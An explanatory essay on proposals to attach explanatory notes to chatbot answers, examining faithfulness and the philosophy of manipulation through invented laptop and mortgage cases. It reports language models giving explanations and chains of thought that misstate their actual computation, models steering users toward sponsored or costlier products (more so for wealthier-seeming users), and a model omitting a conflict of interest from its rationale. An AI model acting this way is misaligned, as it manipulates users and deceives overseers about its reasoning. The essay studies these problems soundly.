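# Explanatory metadata on AI outputs: what it could contain, how it could be produced, and whether it can be trusted

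## What is explanatory metadata, and who proposed it?

Explanatory metadata would consist of a few labelled notes beside each AI chatbot answer, explaining the answer to the person who asked. The proposal concerns products that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

In an invented example, a student asks an electronics shop's chatbot which laptop to buy for university. The chatbot recommends the Model B at €700, and four explanatory notes appear under its answer.

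| Type of note | Text of the note |
|---|---|
| Informative | The chatbot took "university" to mean essays, browsing and video calls. A question that mentioned film editing would have led to another model. |
| Justificatory | The Model B weighs 1.2 kg and runs for 14 hours on one charge, which suits a day of lectures. |
| Causal | The shop instructs the chatbot to put overstocked models first. Without that instruction it would have recommended the Model A. |
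| Precautionary | The chatbot has not checked today's price and does not know what software the course requires. |

Each note is an annotation, labeled by the kind of explanation it gives. An informative annotation covers how the system interpreted the request and how the wording shaped the answer. A justificatory annotation gives reasons that support the answer, or the rule behind it, whether or not they produced it. A causal annotation explains what made the system give this answer and not another. A precautionary annotation covers uncertainty, limits and risks. "Metadata" ordinarily means data about other data, such as the date and camera settings that a phone stores with a photograph. Here it describes a single output.

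Petrocchi, Tiribelli and colleagues introduced the term "explanatory metadata" in *Beyond Technical Transparency* (2025) and proposed the four types together as a safeguard against manipulation by AI. To understand their proposal, it helps to know where a chatbot's answer comes from and what can go wrong when someone explains it.

### Where an answer comes from

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of that randomness, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Petrocchi and colleagues point out that this makes outputs hard to validate and replicate. It also means that each annotation applies only to one output from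 one run. If the shop's chatbot recommends the Model B at noon and the Model A an hour later, each answer needs its own notes, and an accurate note about what caused the answer might have to include chance.

A model that writes piece by piece can still plan ahead. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and before the model began the second line, it already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned ending therefore partly determined the words before it, which a reader could not have known from the text alone.

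Most people also reach a model through an operator, the business or public body that deploys it. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the user's question and that the user usually cannot see. Petrocchi and colleagues give the example of a homework tutor whose operator has told it not to hand out solutions. When a student asks for the answer to an algebra problem, the tutor offers to work through it together and gives a first hint. The reply is friendly and sensible, but it doesn't show whether the operator's rule, the model's training or the student's wording was responsible.

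### A supporting reason and a cause

In the laptop case, the justificatory and causal notes explain the same recommendation differently, and both are true. Low weight and long battery life are good reasons to buy the Model B, and they would be equally good reasons if the chatbot had chosen it by tossing a coin. The deciding factor was the shop's instruction about stock.

The student can test the supporting reason by weighing the laptop, but testing the causal note requires an experiment on the system. Someone has to delete the instruction from the system prompt, ask the system the same question several times, because its answers vary randomly, and see whether the recommendation changes. Researchers call such an altered input a counterfactual. The student cannot run this experiment because they cannot see or edit the system prompt.

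A model can easily supply supporting reasons after the fact. When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the model generates new text, with its earlier answer now part of the input. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) and other recent work call free text in which a model explains its own answer self-explanation, and the 2025 paper treats it as a distinct object of study. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines a good justification as reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense, and holds that a well-trained model can produce them. It also holds that the computation that writes the justification cannot access the one that produced the answer, much as people cannot inspect the workings of their own brains. An explanation can meet the paper's standard for a good justification and still leave out the stock instruction.

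### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what actually determined the output, and its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a reader.

A model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another, running in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add six and nine to make fifteen, write the five and carry the one. A teacher would accept this explanation because the method is valid and the answer is right, but it does not describe what the model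 did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing it.

That finding depends on the tracing method. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Still, the traced pathways look nothing like the procedure of carrying a one.

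Whether the answer is correct is another separate question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, points out that a model can get something wrong and explain faithfully how it did so. Such an explanation is useful because it lets the reader find the mistake. A wrong answer with a convincing but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because the explanation removes the reader's best chance of noticing the error.

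Faithfulness is hard to measure. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the traced pathways for a prompt of a few dozen words, so most studies rely on indirect tests. These tests make different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another. Researchers often change the input and check whether the model's behaviour still fits its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that explained its choice in a dilemma about whether to swerve, with pedestrians at risk. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, the model chose to swerve, contrary to what its explanation had implied. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

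Self-explanations evidently still carry some information about what drives a model's answers. The same study found that they helped other models predict what the explaining model would do on related inputs. For the best performers, they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. However, faithful and unfaithful explanations can look alike to a reader.

### Three things it resembles

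Many current models write out their working before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. The working resembles a causal annotation, but the model uses it as input to produce the answer, whereas an annotation is for the reader. It is also not a dependable record of how the model reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that such text can present a valid path to the solution without being the computation the model performed, and that it can omit factors that affected the result. Anthropic found that when Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace inside the model. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to the hinted answer. A chain of thought may be useful raw material for an annotation, but someone would still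 have to check it.

The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) separates local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the whole model. Explanatory metadata is local. Model documentation concerns the whole model, and may cover its training data, test results and known weaknesses. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation, as the telecoms company Orange notes in *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*. A buyer or regulator can learn from such a document that a model is often wrong about dates, but this only gives a user looking at one particular date a reason to be a little more careful.

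A visible label or hidden watermark that marks content as AI-made is narrower than either, because it only identifies the content's origin. The shop's chatbot could accurately put the same mark on a good recommendation and a bad one. The student would learn from the mark that a machine had written the advice, but not about the overstocked laptops.

### The 2025 proposal

The proposal comes from a short conference paper by Ermanno Petrocchi and Simona Tiribelli of the University of Macerata in Italy, with Berk Buzcu, Elia Pacioni and Davide Calvaresi of HES-SO Valais-Wallis, a Swiss university of applied sciences. They wrote it for IEEE MetroXRAINE, an engineering conference on measurement in extended reality, AI and neural engineering, held in Ancona in October 2025. For the four types, they cite a typology of explanations that Federico Cabitza and colleagues published in 2023.

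Their central claim is ethical. Existing methods in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable, mostly describe how a model works, and mostly for engineers and auditors. Petrocchi and colleagues want explanations to show users what kind of influence an answer has on them and why. They hold that even a correct and helpful answer can be manipulative if it comes without reasons. This claim rests on the indifference view. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) explains that, on this view, people manipulate others when they choose a means of influence because it works rather than because it would show the other person reasons.

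AI systems already attach confidence scores and source rankings to their outputs, and the paper does not claim to have invented metadata for AI explanations. The new element is turning such signals into sentences about how the system interpreted the input, which alternatives it dropped and where it was unsure. The paper calls these annotations "layered", meaning here that several types can accompany one output.

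Petrocchi and colleagues distinguish the idea from three existing approaches. One is to add outside components to a model, most notably retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents from a chosen collection and ties its answer to them. Retrieval lets a reader trace a statement to a source, but Petrocchi and colleagues say they also want to reveal the reasons for an influence on the answer. For example, a shop's chatbot could cite an accurate specification sheet for every feature of the Model B without disclosing the stock instruction. An advantage of retrieval is that the reader can open the document and check it.

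They argue that their annotations would clarify how the model interpreted the request, whereas chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to set out its reasoning step by step, only simulates internal reasoning. This is less persuasive, because calling text an annotation does not change how the model produced it. A sentence such as "this answer rests on points X and Y in your question" may be as much of a simulation as any chain of thought.

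The same difficulty affects the contrast with self-explaining models, which explain their own outputs without outside tools. The authors describe their annotations as modular, verifiable and directed at ethical justification. The annotations can be made modular by design, but verifying them would need a procedure for checking a note against the model, and the paper does not supply one. In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that the reliability of the explanations is a challenge because they "are generated by the same system that exerts influence over the user", and they leave this to future work. They plan to take some of the material from measurements of the model's internal state, which could in principle make the annotations less dependent on the model's own account.

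The paper reports no results. It outlines an algorithm, lists the models and software the authors intend to use, and proposes a three-part evaluation. Users would rate statements such as "I trust this explanation" on a seven-point scale. An experiment would compare the quality of decisions between people who see only the answer and people who also see the annotations. Finally, the authors would check whether the length of the explanations and the number of modules in use vary with users' expertise. The experiment is the most informative part, since it could show whether the annotations improve decisions. None of the three parts would establish whether the annotations are true. Users might even give high trust ratings to false explanations, as they probably would to the claim of carrying the one in 36 + 59.

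Petrocchi and colleagues do not appear to have implemented or tested their scheme. When last checked in August 2026, the publication list on the University of Macerata staff page *Tiribelli Simona* included a 2026 book chapter with Petrocchi on deepfakes and manipulation, but no trial of explanatory metadata. The citation database Scopus then showed no citations of Petrocchi and colleagues. The nearest related work is earlier and on a different subject. In *LLM-based Evaluation Methodology of Explanation Strategies*, Soyarar, Aydoğan and colleagues (2025), including Buzcu and Calvaresi, studied how language models could help evaluate explanations of film recommendations.

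## Why would an AI answer owe its reader an explanation?

Petrocchi and colleagues base their ethical case for explanatory metadata on the indifference view of manipulation, developed by Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. They argue from it that whoever influences people should give them reasons. If their argument is sound, a chatbot owes its readers reasons as well as a correct answer.

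### The indifference view

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines an action as manipulative when the manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have to do so. A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons at all.

The second condition concerns the method, even when the goal is good. A car seller may know that a buyer has excellent reasons to want the car and still manipulate the buyer by appealing to pride, if the seller chooses that appeal because it sells cars. Parents who steer small children by whatever works also count as manipulators, though Klenk suspects that what they do is often permissible. On this view, "manipulative" describes an influence, and showing that the influence is wrong requires a further argument.

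In later texts, Klenk asks what explains the choice of method. *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) discusses a politician who uses rational arguments to win voters over, but only because she thinks arguments are the most effective tactic. She counts as manipulative even if her arguments are good. An accurate justificatory annotation could be manipulative in the same way if a company attached it only to sell more laptops.

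### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

Klenk argues that manipulation can be open, contrary to the popular view that it is hidden influence, which its target does not notice and could not easily notice. In one example, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may know exactly what he is doing, but she cancels the trip. The hidden-influence view also implies that people who see through a trick were never manipulated, which Klenk thinks puts too much of the burden of preventing manipulation on victims.

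Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, also by Klenk, objects that people accept most testimony without conscious deliberation, yet testimony is not manipulation. Peer pressure and charm can also manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. A third view defines manipulation by the intention to trick. This fits software badly, because a marketer who lets an automated test pick the best-selling page design may end up with a manipulative page without meaning to trick anyone.

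The hidden-influence view would have suited explanatory metadata best. On that view, the laptop chatbot's manipulation ends once its causal note mentions the overstocked models, because the influence is no longer hidden. Under Klenk's indifference view, the manipulation continues, because the shop is still using the recommendation to clear its shelves. Petrocchi and colleagues concede that the indifference view is not exhaustive. They prefer it, although it makes their own task harder, because it identifies a norm that good influence should meet.

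### The argument in four steps

Petrocchi and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A language model's answers steer people, and the steering is directed at a goal.
2. Steering is manipulative if a concern to reveal reasons does not explain the choice of means.
3. Explanations attached to the answers reveal the reasons.
4. Attached explanations therefore guard against manipulation.

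The word "reasons" has two meanings here. Klenk means the reader's reasons for doing or believing something. Petrocchi and colleagues mostly mean the reasons behind the influence, or why the system answered as it did. In the laptop case, the student's reasons are the low weight and long battery life, while the reason behind the influence is the shop's surplus stock. A chatbot could reveal either without the other.

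The two meanings often overlap in practice, because where advice comes from can be a reason to follow or ignore it. A student who learns about the stock instruction has good reason to discount the recommendation. But this is true only when the cause bears on the decision. One of the proposal's sample explanations attributes an answer to "semantic clustering with your topic keywords". Even if that were accurate, it would give the student no reason for or against buying the laptop.

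*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) makes a more basic objection. Explaining a decision by the decision-maker's reasons assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and the article argues that black-box models do not meet this condition. It recommends treating the output of explanation methods as causal explanations, because talk of reasons may raise false expectations and lead people to rely on a system too much. This objection counts against notes that begin "I recommended this because", but less against a note that reports the shop's rule, because the people who run a shop do have concerns and beliefs.

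### Does a chatbot have goals?

The first premise requires goals because Klenk's definition excludes accidental influence. In 2021 Klenk wrote mainly about intentions, and doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons when most could not even comprehend causality. The point about causality is weaker now that models can discuss causes and reasons at length. It is still unclear whether models that discuss reasons well choose their words to reveal those reasons.

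Klenk's 2024 texts avoid this difficulty by treating goals as functions. A video site's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching, regardless of what anyone at the company intended. The shop's chatbot easily meets this standard, because its operator set it up to sell overstocked laptops.

A general-purpose assistant with no such instruction is a harder case. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* said that applications such as ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output towards any goal except predicting text, and treated systems tuned for influence as a future prospect. But it also described how developers train models on people's rankings of their outputs. That training gives an answer the further function of being one that people rate highly. The first premise therefore has more support than Klenk gave it at the time.

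The functional reading also helps the proposal because, if a function can stand in for a goal, it can stand in for the aim of revealing reasons. A tutoring system designed to show pupils why each step works could then avoid being manipulative, without anyone having to settle whether it has motives. If a function could not stand in for that aim, all generative AI might count as manipulative by its nature. Klenk regards that result as unhelpful because it would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

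### A correct train time

Petrocchi and colleagues claim that even a correct answer can be manipulative if it comes without reasons. Suppose a traveller asks a station's chatbot for the next train to Bologna, and it correctly replies "14:05, platform 3" without giving reasons. If the claim covers this answer, it covers nearly everything useful a chatbot could say.

The best reply is that a plain statement of fact can reveal a reason. The departure time is the traveller's reason to be on platform 3 by 14:05. The traveller takes it on trust, as people do with most testimony, and Klenk accepts that people often have good reason to act without reflection. The traveller doesn't need a paragraph about how the chatbot read the timetable.

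Suppose the rail company has told the chatbot to leave out a competitor's cheaper train at the same hour. The traveller sees the same words, and the time is still correct, but the company chose the answer to protect its sales. On Klenk's view, the second answer is manipulative and the first is not, although neither has an explanation attached. The example does not refute the second premise, but that premise does not imply that every answer needs an explanation.

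Klenk has another reply to critics who find the definition too broad. The definition does class much ordinary selling as manipulative, but that is acceptable if manipulation is not always wrong. Petrocchi and colleagues cannot easily use this reply, because they treat manipulation as a failure of the duty to offer reasons for one's influence. If manipulation is often harmless, they need to defend that duty separately. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* leaves the moral question open, and allows that the benefits of a manipulative public health campaign might outweigh the harm.

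### A note written after the answer

The third premise is the weakest. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) adopts a narrow reading of the indifference view, where whether an influence is manipulative depends only on the influencer's motives. On this reading, someone who tries to reveal reasons and fails is not manipulating anyone, but someone who happens to reveal reasons while pursuing another end is being manipulative.

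The proposal's algorithm runs in the wrong order for this standard. It gets a finished answer from the model, then collects data about that answer, writes the explanations and joins everything together. If the stock instruction led the chatbot to recommend the Model B, adding four true notes afterwards doesn't change how it reached that recommendation.

The causal note may even be evidence of manipulation. Klenk suggests looking for indifference by comparing a system's output with what it would have given if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. The laptop chatbot's causal note contains a similar comparison, since it says that the chatbot would have recommended the Model A without the stock instruction. It is useful for a student to learn from this that the recommendation was probably manipulative, but the note doesn't make the recommendation less manipulative.

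Defenders of the proposal can reply that the reader receives the answer and the notes together, so the means of influence includes both, and somebody chose to include the notes. Klenk tentatively suggests that the motive to reveal reasons need not be the only or main one, provided that it is robust, meaning that the influencer would choose the same means in a range of other circumstances. If the shop would keep the causal note even if doing so halved sales of the Model B, a concern for the student's reasons explains at least part of what the student sees. Klenk does not settle whose motives count when an organisation is responsible for a system, and a shop's lawyers, managers and engineers may all want the note for different reasons.

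Notes might also change later answers. A shop that had to print its stock rule under every recommendation might drop the rule. That would change how the chatbot chooses its answers, which is what matters on Klenk's view. But this would happen only if the notes were accurate and the shop couldn't remove them, and the proposal guarantees neither.

A more modest version of the argument avoids the timing problem. Klenk distinguishes manipulative action from manipulated behaviour, and the indifference view defines only the action. A student who reads the causal note and buys the Model A has escaped the effect of the shop's recommendation, even though the recommendation was still manipulative. Explanatory metadata could protect people in this way if they act on what they read, but Klenk cites research in which telling people that an advert was personalised did not significantly change their decisions.

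### Explanations that manipulate

An explanation is a way of influencing someone, so the indifference view applies to it too. Klenk developed this point in response to Wang's *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), which discusses the FICO score, a credit rating that most American lenders use. People can find out what kinds of data go into the score, and they learn, for example, that paying bills on time raises it. Wang argues that they gradually come to see such rules as natural and stop asking whether the system is fair, which benefits lenders.

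Klenk agrees that transparency can manipulate people but rejects Wang's account of how. An unfair scoring system is already unfair, and Klenk sees no evidence that describing it accurately makes matters worse. For Klenk, whether transparency is manipulative depends on why the company chose a particular way of being transparent. A company that explains its algorithm in a video is manipulating users if it chose the video to win their favour, but not if it chose it because videos help people learn. Other suspect reasons for choosing an explanation are that it satisfies a regulator or simply that a software library offers it.

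Petrocchi and colleagues plan an evaluation in which users rate how far they trust each explanation. If a developer tried several wordings and kept whichever scored highest, the developer would be choosing the explanation for its effect on trust, regardless of whether it revealed anything. On Klenk's view, that is manipulation. Petrocchi and colleagues also plan to measure the quality of people's decisions, which carries less of this risk.

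Three years before the proposal, one of its authors had already warned about explanations of this kind in *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation* (Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi). The paper examines systems that try to change people's habits and choices, such as health apps. It counts a case as manipulation if the explanation is wrong or biased, if the explanation is correct but the system pursues a different goal from the one the user agreed to, or both. The laptop recommendation fits the second description, because the justificatory note is true but helps to sell a laptop that the chatbot picked for another reason. Showing it without the causal note would make the manipulation more effective.

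Carli and colleagues also recommend ways to make explanations less manipulative:

- The system should adapt its explanation to the questions and objections the user raises, and should not tailor it to a profile of the user.
- Each recommendation should have its own explanation, because a combined one can hide the risks of a single item.
- The most important information should come first, since people's attention falls as they read.

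The 2025 algorithm departs from the first of these recommendations because it fetches a user profile along with the other material for its explanations. The profile is meant to match the depth of an explanation to the reader's expertise, which is reasonable, but it could also help a shop find the wording most likely to persuade each customer. The algorithm goes through the types of explanation in a fixed order, with the causal type last. The note about overstocked laptops would therefore come after the other three, including the flattering one about battery life.

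Carli and colleagues think developers should make a system technically safe before they add sophisticated explanations. They see an explanation as a way for users to check that the system works properly, not as a way to fix it when it doesn't.

Petrocchi and colleagues accept that explanations can manipulate, and they criticise existing methods for this. They write that a system can look open while steering people towards what benefits its operator. They argue that explanations should therefore disclose the reasons for the influence as well as technical facts about the model. They also say that transparency needs active mechanisms to detect and prevent dishonest behaviour, including strategic omission, but their algorithm contains no such mechanism. It saves the underlying data in an audit log, which an inspector might use later, but it does not compare the notes with the data before the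 reader sees them. It also allows individual types of explanation to be switched off, so what the reader learns depends on who controls the settings.

Their homework tutor shows how much this permits. The tutor conveys its operator's rule in friendly words without disclosing the system's configuration, which does little harm because the rule serves the pupil. The shop's chatbot could paraphrase its own rule just as pleasantly, saying it favours models available for immediate delivery. That might well be true of overstocked laptops, but the student still wouldn't know that the chatbot was favouring them because they were overstocked.

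### Is accuracy enough?

Some philosophers deny that reliable AI systems need to explain themselves. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews this position, mainly for high-stakes fields such as medicine. Alex London argues that doctors have long used treatments without understanding why they work, and that requiring explanations could harm patients if the explainable system misses more diseases. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a doctor can justifiably trust a system that reliably gives the right result. Maya Krishnan adds that auditors can look for discrimination in the pattern of a system's decisions without seeing inside it.

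Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, similarly compares AI to human scientists. Irrelevant features can unconsciously affect how a scientist classifies data, and nobody can fully inspect the scientist's mind, yet others can still have rational grounds to trust the result. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) takes a middle position by distinguishing the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that support the decision. It concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. On this view, it would be enough for the metadata to give reasons that support the AI's answer, even if they aren't what produced it.

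These arguments are strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as success. Patient and doctor both want the right diagnosis, so a better success rate serves them both. The laptop shop and the student want different things, and recommending the Model B can be defensible, since it really is light, while serving the shop first. The chatbot could still be unreliable on Durán's account, which requires a system's output to be a sound basis for the decision at hand. A score that claims to read criminality from faces fails that test however well it performs in evaluations, and a recommendation based on surplus stock is no better a guide to what a student needs.

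Buijsman's own reply begins with outcomes, the standard that defenders of accuracy prefer. An accurate system improves decisions only if its users know when to follow it. In one experiment Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, against 55.5% for people working without it, largely because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI. This shows that people can fail to benefit from an accurate system, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in such studies, and attributes this to their failure to make people understand the system. A few explanations designed for a specific task have done better.

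Other replies do not depend on outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, both to plan how to get what they want from an institution and to hold it to account afterwards. Bram Vaassen argues that opaque decisions weaken people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. In practice, both arguments are mainly about being able to contest a decision. Someone whose insurance claim fails may accept every fact in the file and still object to the reasoning, but only if they know what the reasoning was. General information about a system's purpose and error rates can support a complaint about the system as a whole, but Buijsman points out that it does not help much with a single decision.

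Buijsman holds that people must be able to explain the final decision, but not that every AI system must explain itself. This is possible even with an opaque system if the work is carefully divided between people and software. At one insurance company, software approves strong claims automatically and passes the rest to employees, who judge them without AI assistance, so a person can account for every rejection. A hospital system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but does not indicate whether the patient has the condition. The doctor can then justify the diagnosis from the test results alone. Buijsman advises against systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, because people then have little basis for following or rejecting it.

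"Buy the Model B" is an output of that kind, and the student has to decide. A shop's chatbot modelled on the sepsis system would ask which software the course requires and how far the student has to carry the laptop, then compare the laptops. The student could give reasons for the purchase without knowing how the chatbot works. This may protect the student better than notes beneath a ready-made recommendation, although the shop could still choose questions that favour the laptops it wants to sell.

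## What could the annotations say?

Petrocchi and colleagues illustrate their four types of annotation with sample sentences but don't formally define them. For these types, they cite *Quod erat demonstrandum?* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which sorts explanations by what they explain. In its framework, an explanation has three parts: the thing to be explained (the explanandum), the pieces of information that explain it (the explanantia), and a relationship between the two.

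People often misunderstand each other because they want different things explained. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of research on explainable AI, points out that some methods aim to explain a model's prediction and others the thing in the world that the model predicts. "Why the Model B?" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean "Why did the chatbot recommend it?", which calls for a causal note, or "Why would it suit me?", which calls for a justificatory one.

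Annotations that answer different questions go wrong in different ways. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) argues that each kind of explanation needs its own test.

### What makes each type true or false

The proposal's main example of an informative annotation lists the points in the user's question that shaped the answer. Another version would describe how a different wording could have changed the answer. Both are claims about the effect of the wording, so anyone can test them by rewording the question. If a user deletes one of the listed points, asks several times and keeps getting the original answer, the annotation is probably wrong.

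The wording of a request can greatly change a model's answer. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it, and each model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment, then had the user ask for a neutral comparison table first. Across ten models with openly available weights, that request cut recommendations of the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0%. A traveller would learn far more from a note about this effect than from one about the destination and date in the question.

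Petrocchi and colleagues also suggest a note about "attention peaks on key terms". Attention weights are numbers that govern how much the model draws on each earlier token. The note would be true if the weights peaked on those terms, but the same paper concedes that attention does not always show how a model produced an output. The weights might peak on "university" even if deleting that word would leave the recommendation unchanged.

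A justificatory annotation has to give a fact that counts in favour of the answer. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) defines justificatory explanations as explanations of why a decision is good, including appeals to permissions, obligations and prohibitions. The proposal's homework tutor, which withholds solutions because of a rule, is an example of such an appeal.

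Notes of this type can fail because what they state is false, as when the 1.2 kg laptop really weighs 2.1 kg. They can also fail because the fact is no reason for this reader. Low weight does not matter to a student who will leave the laptop on a desk. And a stronger reason can outweigh a real one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but that will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. Philosophers call these pro tanto reasons, meaning that each counts to some extent. A justificatory note can therefore be true even when the advice it supports is bad.

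In older AI systems, a justification was harder to produce than a trace of the system's reasoning. Expert systems applied rules that people had written by hand, and they could produce a trace from those rules alone. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes an analysis in which justifying the system also required a causal model of the subject. For language models, the trace is harder, because they can write a fluent justification on almost any subject but have no list of applied rules to print.

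Yao offers a usable standard for causal annotations, taken from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability. By this standard, the laptop chatbot's causal note is false if the Model B comes up just as often without the stock instruction.

The proposal's only sample causal note, about "semantic clustering", is much harder to test because it doesn't specify what to change. The proposed algorithm also calculates these clusters from both the question and the finished answer, so they cannot have caused that answer. Almost any relevant answer would cluster with the question's keywords, including answers the model did not give.

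A causal note also needs a contrast. The stock instruction explains why the chatbot recommended the Model B rather than the Model A, while the student's question explains why it recommended a laptop rather than a phone. Every explanation includes only some of the causes, so leaving some out does not make a note false, though it may make it misleading.

The proposal's sample of a precautionary annotation is "confidence is only 62% here, so interpret cautiously". That score is well calibrated if about 62 of every 100 answers that receive it are correct, so no single answer can refute it. Other cautions are much easier to check. Someone could check a log to see whether the chatbot looked up today's price, or a contract to see whether a loan carries an exit fee. A caution like "AI can make mistakes" is true but doesn't help the reader decide which answers to doubt, because it applies equally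 to all of them.

### An invented mortgage recommendation

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant whether to take a fixed or a variable rate on a mortgage of €200,000 over 25 years, and says they cannot pay more than €1,100 a month. The bank offers 4.0% fixed for five years (€1,056 a month) or a variable rate that starts at 3.4% (€991 a month). In the system prompt, the bank has instructed the assistant to favour the fixed-rate product. The assistant recommends the fixed rate and attaches this record.

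| Type | Text of the note | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | The assistant treated €1,100 as a limit on every payment, not just the first. If you had asked which loan costs less this year, it would probably have recommended the variable rate. | Customers who ask about this year's cost still get the fixed rate. |
| Justificatory | The fixed payment stays at €1,056 for five years. The variable payment would pass €1,150 if the rate rose by 1.5 points early in the loan. | The loan terms or the arithmetic are wrong, or the customer could afford the higher payment. |
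| Causal | The bank instructs the assistant to favour its fixed-rate loan. The assistant recommended fixed in 19 of 20 test runs with this instruction and in 8 of 20 without it. | The instruction does not exist, or new runs with and without it give similar results. |
| Precautionary | The assistant compared only this bank's loans. It does not know whether you plan to move, and repaying the fixed loan early costs €4,000. | The contract contains no such charge, or the logs show a wider comparison. |

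The justificatory note is sound. Steady payments suit a tight budget, and the customer can redo the arithmetic. But the causal note shows that the bank's instruction raised the chance of this recommendation from 40% to 95%. That makes the instruction a cause by Yao's standard, even though the assistant might have recommended the fixed rate without it. The note gives the counts because it would be too strong to say that the assistant would otherwise have recommended the variable rate.

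A test that deletes the instruction for only one customer can still miss its influence. If this customer's budget were even tighter, the assistant might recommend the fixed rate in all 40 runs, and the bank could truthfully report that its instruction had made no difference. Yet the same instruction might reverse the advice for a customer with large savings who hopes to repay early. Yao prefers causal claims that hold across a wide range of circumstances, which is a good reason to vary the customer as well as the instruction.

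The bank is invented, but the behaviour is common. Of the 23 models that Wu and colleagues tested, 18 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and newer models may behave differently. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well-off (64.1% of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6%). For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 74% and 27%. A causal note that mentioned only the sponsorship would be true, but a well-off traveller might also want to know that their apparent wealth had affected the advice.

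Customers rarely work out such causes for themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 people choose an e-book to receive, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to push those books, 61.2% of its users picked one, compared with 22.4% of people using a search engine that only ranked them higher. Fewer than a quarter of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias.

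In another version of the experiment, people received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. Of these people, 55.5% picked a promoted book, which was not a statistically significant drop. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people may not have connected the label with bias in the chatbot's advice. A causal note would make that connection explicit by reporting how the sponsorship changed the recommendation, but the experiment did not test whether such a note works better.

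*Value Leakage* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a test of models that advise a user choosing between two job offers, one of them from the company that made the model. The scoring separates answers that mention this conflict of interest from answers that admit acting on it. "This assistant belongs to the bank" would only be a mention. To explain the recommendation, a note has to include the admission, as the causal note in the mortgage record does.

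The absence of an admission is harder to interpret. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a model advising a company whose projected income was $30,000 short of the target for its chief executive's bonus. The model's written reasoning mentioned the bonus, but its recommendation gave only business reasons for moving money away from an existing investment. The study concludes that an omission from a shorter rationale does not show deliberate concealment. Similarly, if the causal note doesn't mention the bank's instruction, an inspector can call the note incomplete but would need more evidence to conclude that the omission was deliberate.

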